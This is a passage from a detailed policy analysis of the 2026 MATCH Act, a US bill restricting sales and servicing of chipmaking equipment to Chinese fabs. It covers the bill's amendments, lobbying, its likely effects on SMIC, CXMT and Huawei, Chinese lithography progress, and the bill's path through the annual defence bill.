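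The bill still covers every Chinese-owned fab with advanced production, so Huawei and Hua Hong could still come under it, but only because of what they make. It would not cover Hua Hong's ordinary fabs, or a Huawei site that did neither advanced production nor toolmaking.

The substitute still covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through the 2022 procurement law, but only if American end-user or end-use controls already applied on 1 January 2026. The wording is unclear on whether those controls must have applied to the company or to the individual facility. Freifeld's *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* reported that American curbs applied to CXMT's advanced facilities, so if the condition refers to facilities, the bill would not cover a CXMT site making older memory. Freifeld read the draft this way, describing a ban on foreign sales to the facilities that Washington had already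 barred from using American tools.

Chinese toolmakers get no such relief. The bill covers every facility of any chipmaking equipment company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whether or not the company was already under American controls. Baumgartner removed only the non-binding list of ten toolmakers. Foreign suppliers would still face a presumption of denial if they wanted to sell parts to any of the covered companies.

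### Exports and repairs

The switch to a presumption of denial would let the hypothetical Fab B ask for an exception when it ordered an immersion machine. The request would probably be denied, but the introduced text would have ruled out approval entirely.

The change is larger for servicing. Under the substitute published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an ASML engineer would need a licence to repair a machine at SMIC, but the government reviewing the application would not have to presume denial. Spare parts are exports, however, and exports to SMIC would still face a presumption of denial, so ASML could be allowed to send an engineer but not the parts for the repair.

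The reporting requirements make even this concession uncertain. By day 180 the agencies would have to certify that exports were subject to a presumption of denial and that servicing applications were reviewed "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard as exports, which would bring back much of what Baumgartner had taken out, or it could mean that American and allied officials must use the same standard as each other. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, because the definition of countrywide controls separates servicing from exports.

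Allies that miss the deadline face a similar difficulty. A matching ally needs only a presumption of denial for sales to covered facilities, but for a country that has not matched, the United States must impose controls "prohibiting" such sales. An ally would therefore have some reason to adopt its own controls, since it could then decide which exceptions to allow. But if the agencies lifted American controls and then found that the ally's licensing practices had materially weakened the ally's controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days.

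The substitute also suggests more ways to extend American controls abroad, including removing the exemptions for allied countries and using General Prohibition 10 to cover servicing, both of which McGuire had proposed in November. When the new rules came out, BIS would have to write to the chief executives of foreign companies that make chokepoint equipment, such as ASML, setting out their obligations and the penalties, which would make it hard for the companies to claim later that they had not known.

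### The clause on unilateral controls

Section 4 of the substitute appears to address the American toolmakers' complaint about unequal rules. It provides that nothing in the act directs the agencies to adopt unilateral controls that an allied supplier country's controls do not match in practical effect.

Read literally, this provision conflicts with the bill's central mechanism, which requires the agencies to extend American controls to an ally's machines when the ally's own controls do not match. If those extended controls count as unilateral, then under section 4 the bill does not direct the agencies to impose them, and the deadline loses most of its effect.

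The conflict disappears if "unilateral" means controls that bind only American exporters, as many existing controls do. Extending the rules to Dutch and Japanese machines would then put everyone under the same controls, and section 4 would mainly affect the requirement for new rules on American exporters by day 240. BIS would not have to apply those rules until allies had matched them or the United States had extended its own rules to allied machines. Baumgartner probably intended this narrower reading, because the other would make a large part of the bill pointless.

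But an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands or China could adopt the literal reading, and the bill's limits on judicial review would make that choice hard to challenge. Section 4 does not forbid anything, so BIS could still impose unilateral controls under the powers it already has.

### Who wanted the changes

Micron, the largest American memory chipmaker, was the bill's strongest corporate supporter. According to Freifeld's sources, Micron's representatives spoke to lawmakers throughout the drafting, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held closed meetings with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Micron argued that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar energy, and that this would threaten national security. Micron also had a commercial interest, since it competes with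 CXMT and YMTC.

The toolmakers had the opposite interest, because they lose sales when governments restrict exports. Freifeld's sources named Tokyo Electron, Lam, Applied Materials and KLA among the companies lobbying on the bill. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, met Lutnick in April. Legis1 found that ASML's American subsidiary reported $70,000 a quarter for lobbying in the second half of 2025, while Applied Materials reported $60,000 and KLA $50,000. But those filings predate the bill and concern export controls in general.

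Neither SEMI, the toolmakers' trade body, nor any company seems to have said publicly which clauses it asked Baumgartner to change, but the substitute fits their interests closely. Lam and Tokyo Electron benefit from the removal of cryogenic etching, ASML and Tokyo Electron from the softer rule on servicing, and the American firms from section 4. The bill still covered both of Micron's main Chinese competitors, and the two companies Baumgartner removed, Huawei and Hua Hong, are not among the rivals Micron had complained about. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests the compromise was as much between chipmakers and toolmakers as between Congress and its allies.

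TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's view that the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix could gain more than Micron from limits on Chinese memory production, because they have larger market shares. But they could lose if the final rules affected their own fabs in China. The substitute keeps the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs.

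Tom's Hardware reported in April that the allied governments of the Netherlands and Japan had declined to comment publicly. The longer deadline and softer licensing policy would help them, but it is unclear whether either government asked for these changes.

### The vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Members had first adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote, so the bill they sent to the full House may differ in places from the substitute. Scott Perry, a Republican, offered another amendment and withdrew it.

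Members of both parties supported the MATCH Act. The committee split 25 to 19 on two other questions that day, apparently along party lines. If the same 44 members voted on the act, at least 11 Democrats must have supported it, even if every Republican did too.

Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. That is too sweeping, because China already has many of these machines and makes some of its own. Michael McCaul, a former chairman, focused on fairness. In the Office of Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), he complained that allies were "backfilling" sales that American companies had given up, and blamed the Biden administration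 for relying on trust. He did not mention that the Dutch and Japanese countrywide controls of 2023 dated from that administration. He also referred to a 150-day deadline and to stopping technicians, although the text before the committee allowed 240 days and no longer required officials to refuse servicing.

The official summary does not name the eight opponents or give their reasons, and none of them appears to have published an explanation. The closest thing to a case against the bill comes from Gregory Meeks, who had signed the February letter. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*, he objected that the committee had advanced technically complex measures without consulting enough experts and companies or hearing from Kessler in public. He also thought Congress should leave detailed technical rules to BIS,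 which can draw on the expertise and intelligence of four agencies. The statement is about the committee's work that day as a whole and does not mention the MATCH Act or how Meeks voted on it.

This objection is consistent with the February letter, which had asked the administration to act under its existing powers. But the administration had not visibly done so, which weakens the objection. Kate Koren, who left BIS for CSIS earlier in 2026, told Freifeld that both parties largely agreed the bureau had not been functioning as it should. The substitute partly addresses Meeks's concern by giving the agencies more discretion and letting companies submit information confidentially, but it still sets a minimum list of machines in law.

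## Whether cutting off machines and servicing would slow China

The case for the bill depends on how much losing foreign suppliers would slow Chinese chipmaking. Chinese fabs would stop receiving new machines and gradually run short of spare parts and of engineers who know the machines already installed. The loss of new machines is fairly easy to estimate. Nobody has good evidence on how fast the installed ones would deteriorate, and forecasts of when Chinese machines could replace them differ by years.

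### What Chinese fabs get from abroad

Chinese fabs depend most on foreign suppliers for immersion lithography. ASML had 98.7 percent of the world market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest, according to the AI Futures Project's June 2026 study, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share at 90 percent, but the dependence is the same either way. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML machines already in China produce every advanced chip the country makes.

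ChinaTalk puts Chinese etching and deposition technology at or near the level that advanced chips require, though the machines may be slower and Chinese toolmakers could not immediately replace whole fleets of Tokyo Electron equipment. China is more exposed in memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists Lam and Tokyo Electron as the main suppliers of machines that etch the vertical holes through stacked memory chips. Export controls cover Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's, so matching controls on Tokyo Electron's machines would directly affect China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

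The toolmakers also have a large support operation in China. TechPowerUp reported that in 2023 ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines there, along with 16 offices and 12 warehouses. Most of those machines were not immersion models. McGuire counted 15 to 20 immersion machines a year going to China in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024.

### How long the machines would run without ASML

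The boldest estimate is one year, which ChinaTalk attributes to unnamed "experts". An older Tom's Hardware article, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, gave a similar figure for ASML's advanced machines. ASML kept servicing them, so that estimate was never tested.

Other supporters of a ban are vaguer. McGuire testified that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, but in the same testimony made the weaker claim that a servicing ban would cause China's advanced production to "degrade". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, endorsed the bill in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) and wrote that experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography machines running. None of these sources gives a failure rate or the data to calculate one.

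Whether the machines become "inoperable" may also be the wrong test of a servicing ban. A ban would probably reduce advanced production well before the machines stopped, because a poorly maintained machine could lose the precise alignment that repeated patterning needs and still print 28 nm chips well.

The closest test began in October 2022, when new US rules led American toolmakers to stop all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. By McGuire's account, SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced site, lost access to all American technology but still expanded its capacity and improved its yields. That would have been very difficult if its American machines had failed within a year. McGuire credits continued help from allied toolmakers, which the MATCH Act would end. Lithography machines may also be harder to maintain than etching machines. The episode is therefore a reason to doubt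 the one-year estimate, but not to assume that a wider ban would have little effect.

China would not lose all the engineers who service its machines. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers locally and often use subcontractors, so a fab could hire many of the same people at higher pay. For some jobs, ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, who would be harder to replace. TrendForce relayed a claim in *The National Interest* that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML machine while trying to copy it and had to ask the company for help. The claim comes from a single report based on unnamed sources, and taking a machine apart to copy it is different from maintaining it.

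Parts would be a bigger problem. A fab that could no longer buy lasers from Cymer or Gigaphoton would need a Chinese supplier such as Beijing RSLaser, or an unauthorised copy. The upgraded ASML machines described in late 2025 suggest that fabs can get some other parts without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware reported that former lithography specialists did some of the upgrades and that some of the parts came from machines dismantled abroad. That source is limited, and a fleet that relied on it would probably shrink as fabs stripped some machines to repair others.

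A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, with the most precise work suffering first.

### SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reported finding it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and classes it as a 7 nm process. The next version, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser. TrendForce has described the older N+2 as SMIC's most stable advanced process, with the best yield.

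TechInsights expects N+3 to have low yields for AI chips because they are much larger than phone chips. A standard approximation shows why. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that escape them is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70 percent yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives these yields for larger dies:

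| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI chip | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, its 2025 AI chip | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% |

The 70 percent is an assumption, so the other yields are only illustrations. But they are consistent with a Tom's Hardware report that only about one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, meets its target. They also fit Huawei's decision to use smaller dies in the 950, which Epoch AI attributes to yield.

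Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the 950 on N+3, the process that TechInsights considered unsuitable for such chips. Both could be right, since Huawei may accept yields too low for an ordinary commercial product.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by a factor of about three. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts current output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. An article on 3DTested projects capacity at SMIC alone of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

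Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the figures. Nikkei's sources described output of chips at roughly the 7 nm and 5 nm levels, while the higher figures are for "advanced-node" capacity, which may include SMIC's 14 nm lines. A fab's capacity also exceeds its output while the company is still installing and adjusting machines. The lower figure covers the whole country, so the gap does not come from leaving out other companies.

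Because SMIC's quarterly results combine all its fabs, they do not show whether a cutoff would slow China. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) puts the company's monthly capacity in the third quarter at 1.12 million wafers, counted as 200-millimetre wafers. By area, that equals about 500,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced fabs use, so advanced chips would account for between 4 and 12 percent of the total. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity that quarter, so if it lost advanced machines, it would have few idle ones to replace them and would have to take capacity from other products.

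### Huawei's AI chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported 1.5 million for 2026. Some other figures look different because they count dies, and each of these Ascend chips contains two. The 1.6 million dies that the American Enterprise Institute mentions would make 800,000 chips. The article on 3DTested cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could build up to 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate it could make 2.4 million two-die chips a year, if it had enough memory.

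Huawei does not have that much memory. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how it gets by:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the overall conclusion does not depend on them. Chinese HBM would supply less than a sixth of the chips, and Huawei's total output would equal less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia ships in 2026.

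A rough calculation supports the view that memory, not SMIC, is the main limit. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million dies. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, and at the 35 percent yield above, 49 would work. SMIC would need to process fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, or about 9,000 if it also made every die for the 910Cs. Even allowing for packaging losses, that is well below the lowest estimate of China's advanced output.

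Other customers still complain of a shortage at SMIC, because phone processors and rival AI chips compete for the same production lines. But KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, so they could protect AI chips if total capacity fell.

China would find it harder to protect its memory supply. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. That expansion would require many new machines.

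Over the next two years, a ban would therefore probably limit China's AI chips more by holding back CXMT than SMIC. Even critics of the bill expect it to hurt CXMT. CSIS warned that abruptly losing ASML's machines or servicing would reduce production at CXMT and YMTC, and objected that this would raise memory prices during a worldwide shortage.

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, even with CXMT's planned expansion. That also limits how much a ban could add. Someone who thinks the gap is already wide enough has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a new ban. Supporters can answer that existing controls created much of the gap and that, without a new ban, CXMT's expansion will weaken those controls.

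### An estimate of lost capacity

Suppose that China has 180 immersion machines and that all foreign sales, parts and servicing end on the same day. The AI Futures Project gives 180 as the number of DUV machines that China imported from 2021 to 2024. The project must mean immersion machines, because the total is consistent with McGuire's yearly counts. The figure leaves out machines bought before 2021 or after 2024, so the true fleet is larger.

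If a share f of the working machines fails each year, and the failures are spread evenly, then after two years:

machines left = 180 × (1 − f)²

share of two years' output lost = 1 − (1 − f/2)²

| Share failing each year | Machines left after two years | Output lost over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 162 | 5% |
| 10% | 146 | 10% |
| 25% | 101 | 23% |
| 50% | 45 | 44% |
| 100% | 0 | 75% |

The last row matches the claim that every machine would be inoperable within a year. The first row might apply if local engineers and Chinese parts suppliers could do nearly everything ASML does. The loss of output in the last row is 15 times that in the first, and the published evidence rules out little of the range between them. A larger fleet would change the number of machines left but not the percentages.

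Lost purchases are easier to estimate. If China would otherwise have bought 40 immersion machines a year, less than half the number it bought in 2024, it would have 80 fewer after two years. It would lose about as many if a quarter of its existing machines failed each year. Unless they fail faster than that, the ban on sales would do at least as much damage as the ban on servicing, and supporters can be much more confident of its effect.

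The effect on AI chips also depends on where the remaining machines go. At 120 passes per wafer, one immersion machine running nonstop at top speed could process about 20,000 wafers a year. If machines in practice process half that many, China would need 24 of them to make 20,000 advanced wafers a month, and 72 to make 60,000. These estimates are probably too high, since fabs use cheaper machines for many layers.

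Even if a quarter of the fleet failed each year, the 101 machines left would be enough to maintain today's advanced logic production, provided the government could take machines from other work. That would be difficult because memory makers need them too, the older models are less precise, and moving a lithography machine without ASML's help is risky. But production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances might well fall before production of AI chips did.

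A ban could prevent China's planned expansion even if it barely reduced current output. By the same calculation, producing 100,000 advanced wafers a month would require 120 machines for logic chips alone.

### Machines made in China

China began producing its own immersion machines in 2026, but only in very small numbers. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the production in July. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that had absorbed teams from SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

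*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the five machines as a move towards "limited commercial deployment", which is more accurate than "mass production". Reuters' source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said a fab needs speed, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, which a first batch cannot demonstrate.

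If all 25 machines arrive by the end of 2027 and each does half the work of an ASML machine, they would replace about 12 ASML machines. That would make up for most of the 18 machines lost in two years at a 5 percent failure rate, but less than a sixth of the 79 lost at 25 percent.

The table separates machines in regular use from those that still have to prove themselves:

| Chinese machines | Position in late 2026 |
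|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | In commercial use; some at or near the level needed for advanced chips |
| Dry lithography | Sold mainly for packaging and other less demanding work; SMEE says newer machines are entering volume production |
| Immersion DUV | First few production machines, still needing tests |
| EUV | Prototype only; no working chips reported |

SMEE said in November that over 90 percent of the key components in its machines for wafer production were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This is the company's own figure, and it does not show that chipmakers want the machines. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. The remaining foreign components could also be the hardest to replace.

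The EUV machine is much further from use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had built a prototype, and the AI Futures Project says the prototype can produce some EUV light. The government project used parts from older ASML machines and from Canon and Nikon equipment, and relied heavily on former ASML employees. Chinese media had earlier claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware found no primary source for the claim.

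### When Chinese lithography might catch up

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that fully Chinese DUV machines would exist by 2030, along with EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter test. It expects large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s, and of 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

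The project based these dates on ASML's own history. It judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to produce the 1980i, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years later. Adding 8 or 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 or 2036. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's lithography industry, gives a range of 2032 to 2038.

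This is a reasonable starting point but probably too slow as a final forecast. China already knows which approaches worked for ASML, can study ASML's machines, and has more state money behind it. The project acknowledges all of this, and adds that AI could speed up software, simulation and experiments by an amount it cannot estimate. Production also began before 2027, the earliest date given in previous reports. But those first machines are probably suited to 28 nm chips, so an early start does not mean that 7 nm production will follow equally early. Chinese suppliers of optics and light-sensitive chemicals also have much less experience than ASML's.

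### Did the controls create China's toolmakers?

ASML argues that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. CSIS agrees, and thinks each new restriction shortens the period in which China needs Western equipment.

The Chinese government was trying to build these machines long before the United States began restricting equipment for Chinese chipmakers in 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002 and joined a state programme to develop DUV lithography that year. That effort fell short, and the government began another in 2008. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a goal of producing EUV machines.

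But money alone did not win the toolmakers customers, because Chinese fabs preferred proven foreign machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no manufacturer had dared to use a domestic lithography machine. The controls changed this for other kinds of equipment. The AI Futures Project reports very strong sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines as fabs responded to the restrictions. According to McGuire, Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their market share between 2020 and 2023, though it remained small. State investment and American controls both increased in those years, so it is unclear from the timing how much each contributed.

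Chinese lithography had the same government backing as etching and faced the same controls, but it made much less progress. Progress evidently depends a great deal on how difficult the technology is, whatever the incentives.

The clearest case of a control creating a competitor involves Huawei. The United States cut the company off from TSMC in September 2020, and Huawei responded by supporting Chinese toolmakers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of Huawei, dates from 2021. The team at its affiliate Yuliangsheng now works on Aishengna's immersion machine. American Affairs describes the Huawei network as one of two camps in the Chinese equipment industry, competing with the older toolmakers for money and influence. ASML can fairly cite this history, but the measure that prompted it denied Huawei finished chips when ASML could still sell immersion machines to China.

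### Would China stop if sales went on?

China's recent policy suggests that cutting off machines and servicing would not slow it. In December 2025 the government told fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, according to CSIS. At the time, ASML could still sell the 1980i to most of the country, and Washington and Beijing had a trade truce. Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year waivers to keep importing foreign DUV machines for their Chinese fabs. China could not have applied the rule strictly to lithography, because Chinese companies met only about 1 percent of the country's lithography needs.

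The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, has reported much the same view. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites industry observers who called the switch to Chinese chips "irreversible", whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making the controls look futile. But if the observers are right, continued sales would not persuade China to give up its own machines either.

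Most machines for hybrid bonding, a method of joining chips face to face, are outside export controls. Chinese companies have bought more of these machines from foreign suppliers while still developing their own. Epoch AI found that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. In March 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine.

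Sales can nevertheless slow the adoption of Chinese machines. A fab that can buy from ASML gets better yields and higher output, so it has little reason to risk production on a domestic alternative. If it couldn't buy from ASML, it would have to work with Chinese toolmakers and help them fix their machines, much as TSMC did with ASML. This is the most convincing form of ASML's argument, because a lithography machine improves mainly through use in a working fab.

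CNAS replies that sales and servicing also help Chinese competitors, since local engineers learn from the foreign machines they install and repair. Chinese companies can also take imported machines apart, and the EUV prototype already contains parts from some of them. A ban would cut off part of that supply and could leave fabs with fewer working machines and less time to test new ones. But it would also give thousands of trained local engineers a reason to seek work at Chinese toolmakers.

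A ban would probably bring Chinese immersion machines into wide use sooner but leave China with fewer machines for several years. How good that would be for the United States depends on how long the shortage lasts. If UBS is right, China could be making immersion machines in volume by about 2030, and a ban passed now might restrict its chipmaking for only a few years. If the AI Futures Project is closer to the truth, China could lose most of a decade's growth in advanced production, even if the ban brought its own machines forward by two or three years.

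## The bill in the annual defence bill, June to October 2026

After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April, the bill still needed a majority in the full House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Few bills get that far on their own, so its supporters tried to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorises spending for the armed forces each year. Congress treats the NDAA as "must-do" before the end of the calendar year, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee calls the 2027 version the 66th annual NDAA.

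A president cannot veto one part of a bill, so if the final NDAA included the MATCH Act, Trump could stop it only by vetoing the whole defence bill. He did that in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him. Opponents of the act therefore have a better chance of removing it before the final vote, in negotiations that take place mostly in private.

### How two bills become one

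The House and the Senate each write their own NDAA. In the Senate, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee usually gather amendments with broad support into one large "manager's amendment". Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text, and each chamber votes on it without further changes. In several recent years the Senate did not pass its own version, so the negotiators worked from its committee's bill. A provision can therefore become law even if neither chamber included it in its own version, and negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber has passed.

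The GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers fill domestic orders before selling to China, disappeared that way in 2025. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the manager's package included it. The Senate passed the whole defence bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Senate, House Start Crafting Conference 2026 NDAA*. Disputed provisions delayed the final text by a few days, and the negotiators published it on 7 December (Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025)). The text left out the GAIN AI Act, MeriTalk reported.

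### Baumgartner's June amendment

Baumgartner drafted an amendment dated 16 June to add the MATCH Act to the House version of the NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the main terms of the April committee substitute, including the 240-day deadline for allies.

Two provisions seem designed to make the bill easier for allies to accept. One requires the agencies to consult "United States partners and allies" when they decide which machines and facilities need controls. The Dutch government could use this to argue about a component or an older dry lithography machine, but it could not get ASML's immersion machines removed, because the amendment puts them on a minimum list that the agencies cannot shorten.

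The other lets the agencies report to Congress in confidence when they certify that all allies have matched American controls, give reasons for extending the deadline, or submit the yearly report on the controls in force. An ally that feared Chinese retaliation could then tighten its licensing without announcing it. The Dutch and Japanese governments already prefer to work this way, if CSIS is right that they have discreetly limited supplies to advanced Chinese fabs. The amendment would also accept unpublished measures if they had "the same practical effect" as the required controls.

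But outsiders could not check whether an administration had certified weak allied controls as adequate. Members of the two committees that received the certification could, but they would have to keep it confidential. The confidentiality clause does not mention the list of allies that have failed to adopt matching controls, so the agencies have clearer authority to conceal an ally's compliance than its failure to comply.

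The amendment also corrects a faulty cross-reference in the clause on components such as electrostatic chucks. But in the clause on restoring American controls after an ally weakens its own, the amendment mistakenly cites the paragraph on certification instead of the one that imposes the controls.

### What the House passed

The House does not appear to have voted on the amendment. The Rules Committee decides which amendments members may debate, and the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists those it allowed. The list includes every number up to 320 except 43, and none of the listed amendments contains the MATCH Act. The only one under Baumgartner's name would add $5 million for materials that make munitions more lethal.

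The list also omits an amendment from Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have required licences for exports of certain chips to China. The list does include two other amendments from Mast, one on payment for unused leave and one on military workloads. The Rules Committee may therefore have wanted to keep export controls out of the bill generally, although it doesn't seem to have given a reason.

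The House passed the NDAA on 22 July. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the bill authorises about $1.15 trillion and bars the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese chips made on silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. Members also approved an inventory of the older chips in major weapons. Unlike the MATCH Act, which concerns what China can buy from abroad, these provisions concern the American military's purchases from China.

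The House also added the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill on voter eligibility that Democrats oppose. That gave negotiators a much larger dispute to settle before they could finish the NDAA.

### The Senate manager's amendment

The MATCH Act did better in the Senate. A news report of 15 July, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), said the manager's amendment would include the act and two bills about chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in decisions on selling advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of advanced chips they export.

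The Senate had not adopted the manager's amendment, although some later accounts treated the three bills as already part of its NDAA. On 14 July, Democrats had voted against opening debate on the NDAA because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Senators withdrew the motion to take up the NDAA on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. By late September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the NDAA was stuck until after the November elections. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills on 15 October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, but they had only a committee version for the Senate.

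The MATCH Act was therefore in a weaker procedural position than the GAIN AI Act, which the full Senate had approved a year earlier. But if the Senate again passed no bill of its own, negotiators could still take the MATCH Act from the manager's amendment.

### Which deadline applies to which text

American Compass, a conservative policy group, calls the act in the manager's amendment a "stronger version" of the one the House committee approved, but does not explain how it is stronger. The Senate wording does not appear to be public, so the deadline and the servicing rule are unconfirmed.

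The most likely starting point for the measure in the manager's amendment is S. 4281, which Pete Ricketts introduced in April, because Roll Call describes the measure as his. S. 4281 would give allies 150 days. The text published by the U.S. Congress would require licences for exports to covered facilities and for servicing there, "with a policy of denying such license". If the senators kept those two provisions, their version would be considerably stricter than the House committee's.

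| Text | Deadline for allies | Servicing at covered facilities |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate bills as introduced in April | 150 days | Licence required; policy of denial |
| House committee substitute, April | 240 days | Licence required; no stated policy |
| Baumgartner's amendment, June | 240 days | Licence required; no stated policy |
| NDAA passed by the House, July | No MATCH Act provision found | No MATCH Act provision found |
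| Senate manager's amendment, July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Press reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days. Both bills set that deadline when introduced, and the manager's amendment may keep it, but the reporters could also have been repeating the April figure. The House committee's version allows 240 days. If the negotiators adopted the act, they would have to settle on a deadline.

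The difference in servicing may matter more than the extra 90 days, because only the House wording would let officials approve a repair at SMIC.

### The campaign for inclusion

Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, led the senators who wanted the three bills in the NDAA. The committee handles export controls, but its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, did not signal support until December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

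American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action (the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise on 27 August. The groups addressed House leaders because the House had passed its NDAA without the bills, while the Senate's managers had already agreed to include them.

The groups argued that existing controls had brought "extraordinary benefits" but that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting gaps in them. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, quoted them as calling it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools needed to challenge American dominance. They made the same argument for the MATCH Act as its sponsors had originally, that American and allied controls on important machines should match.

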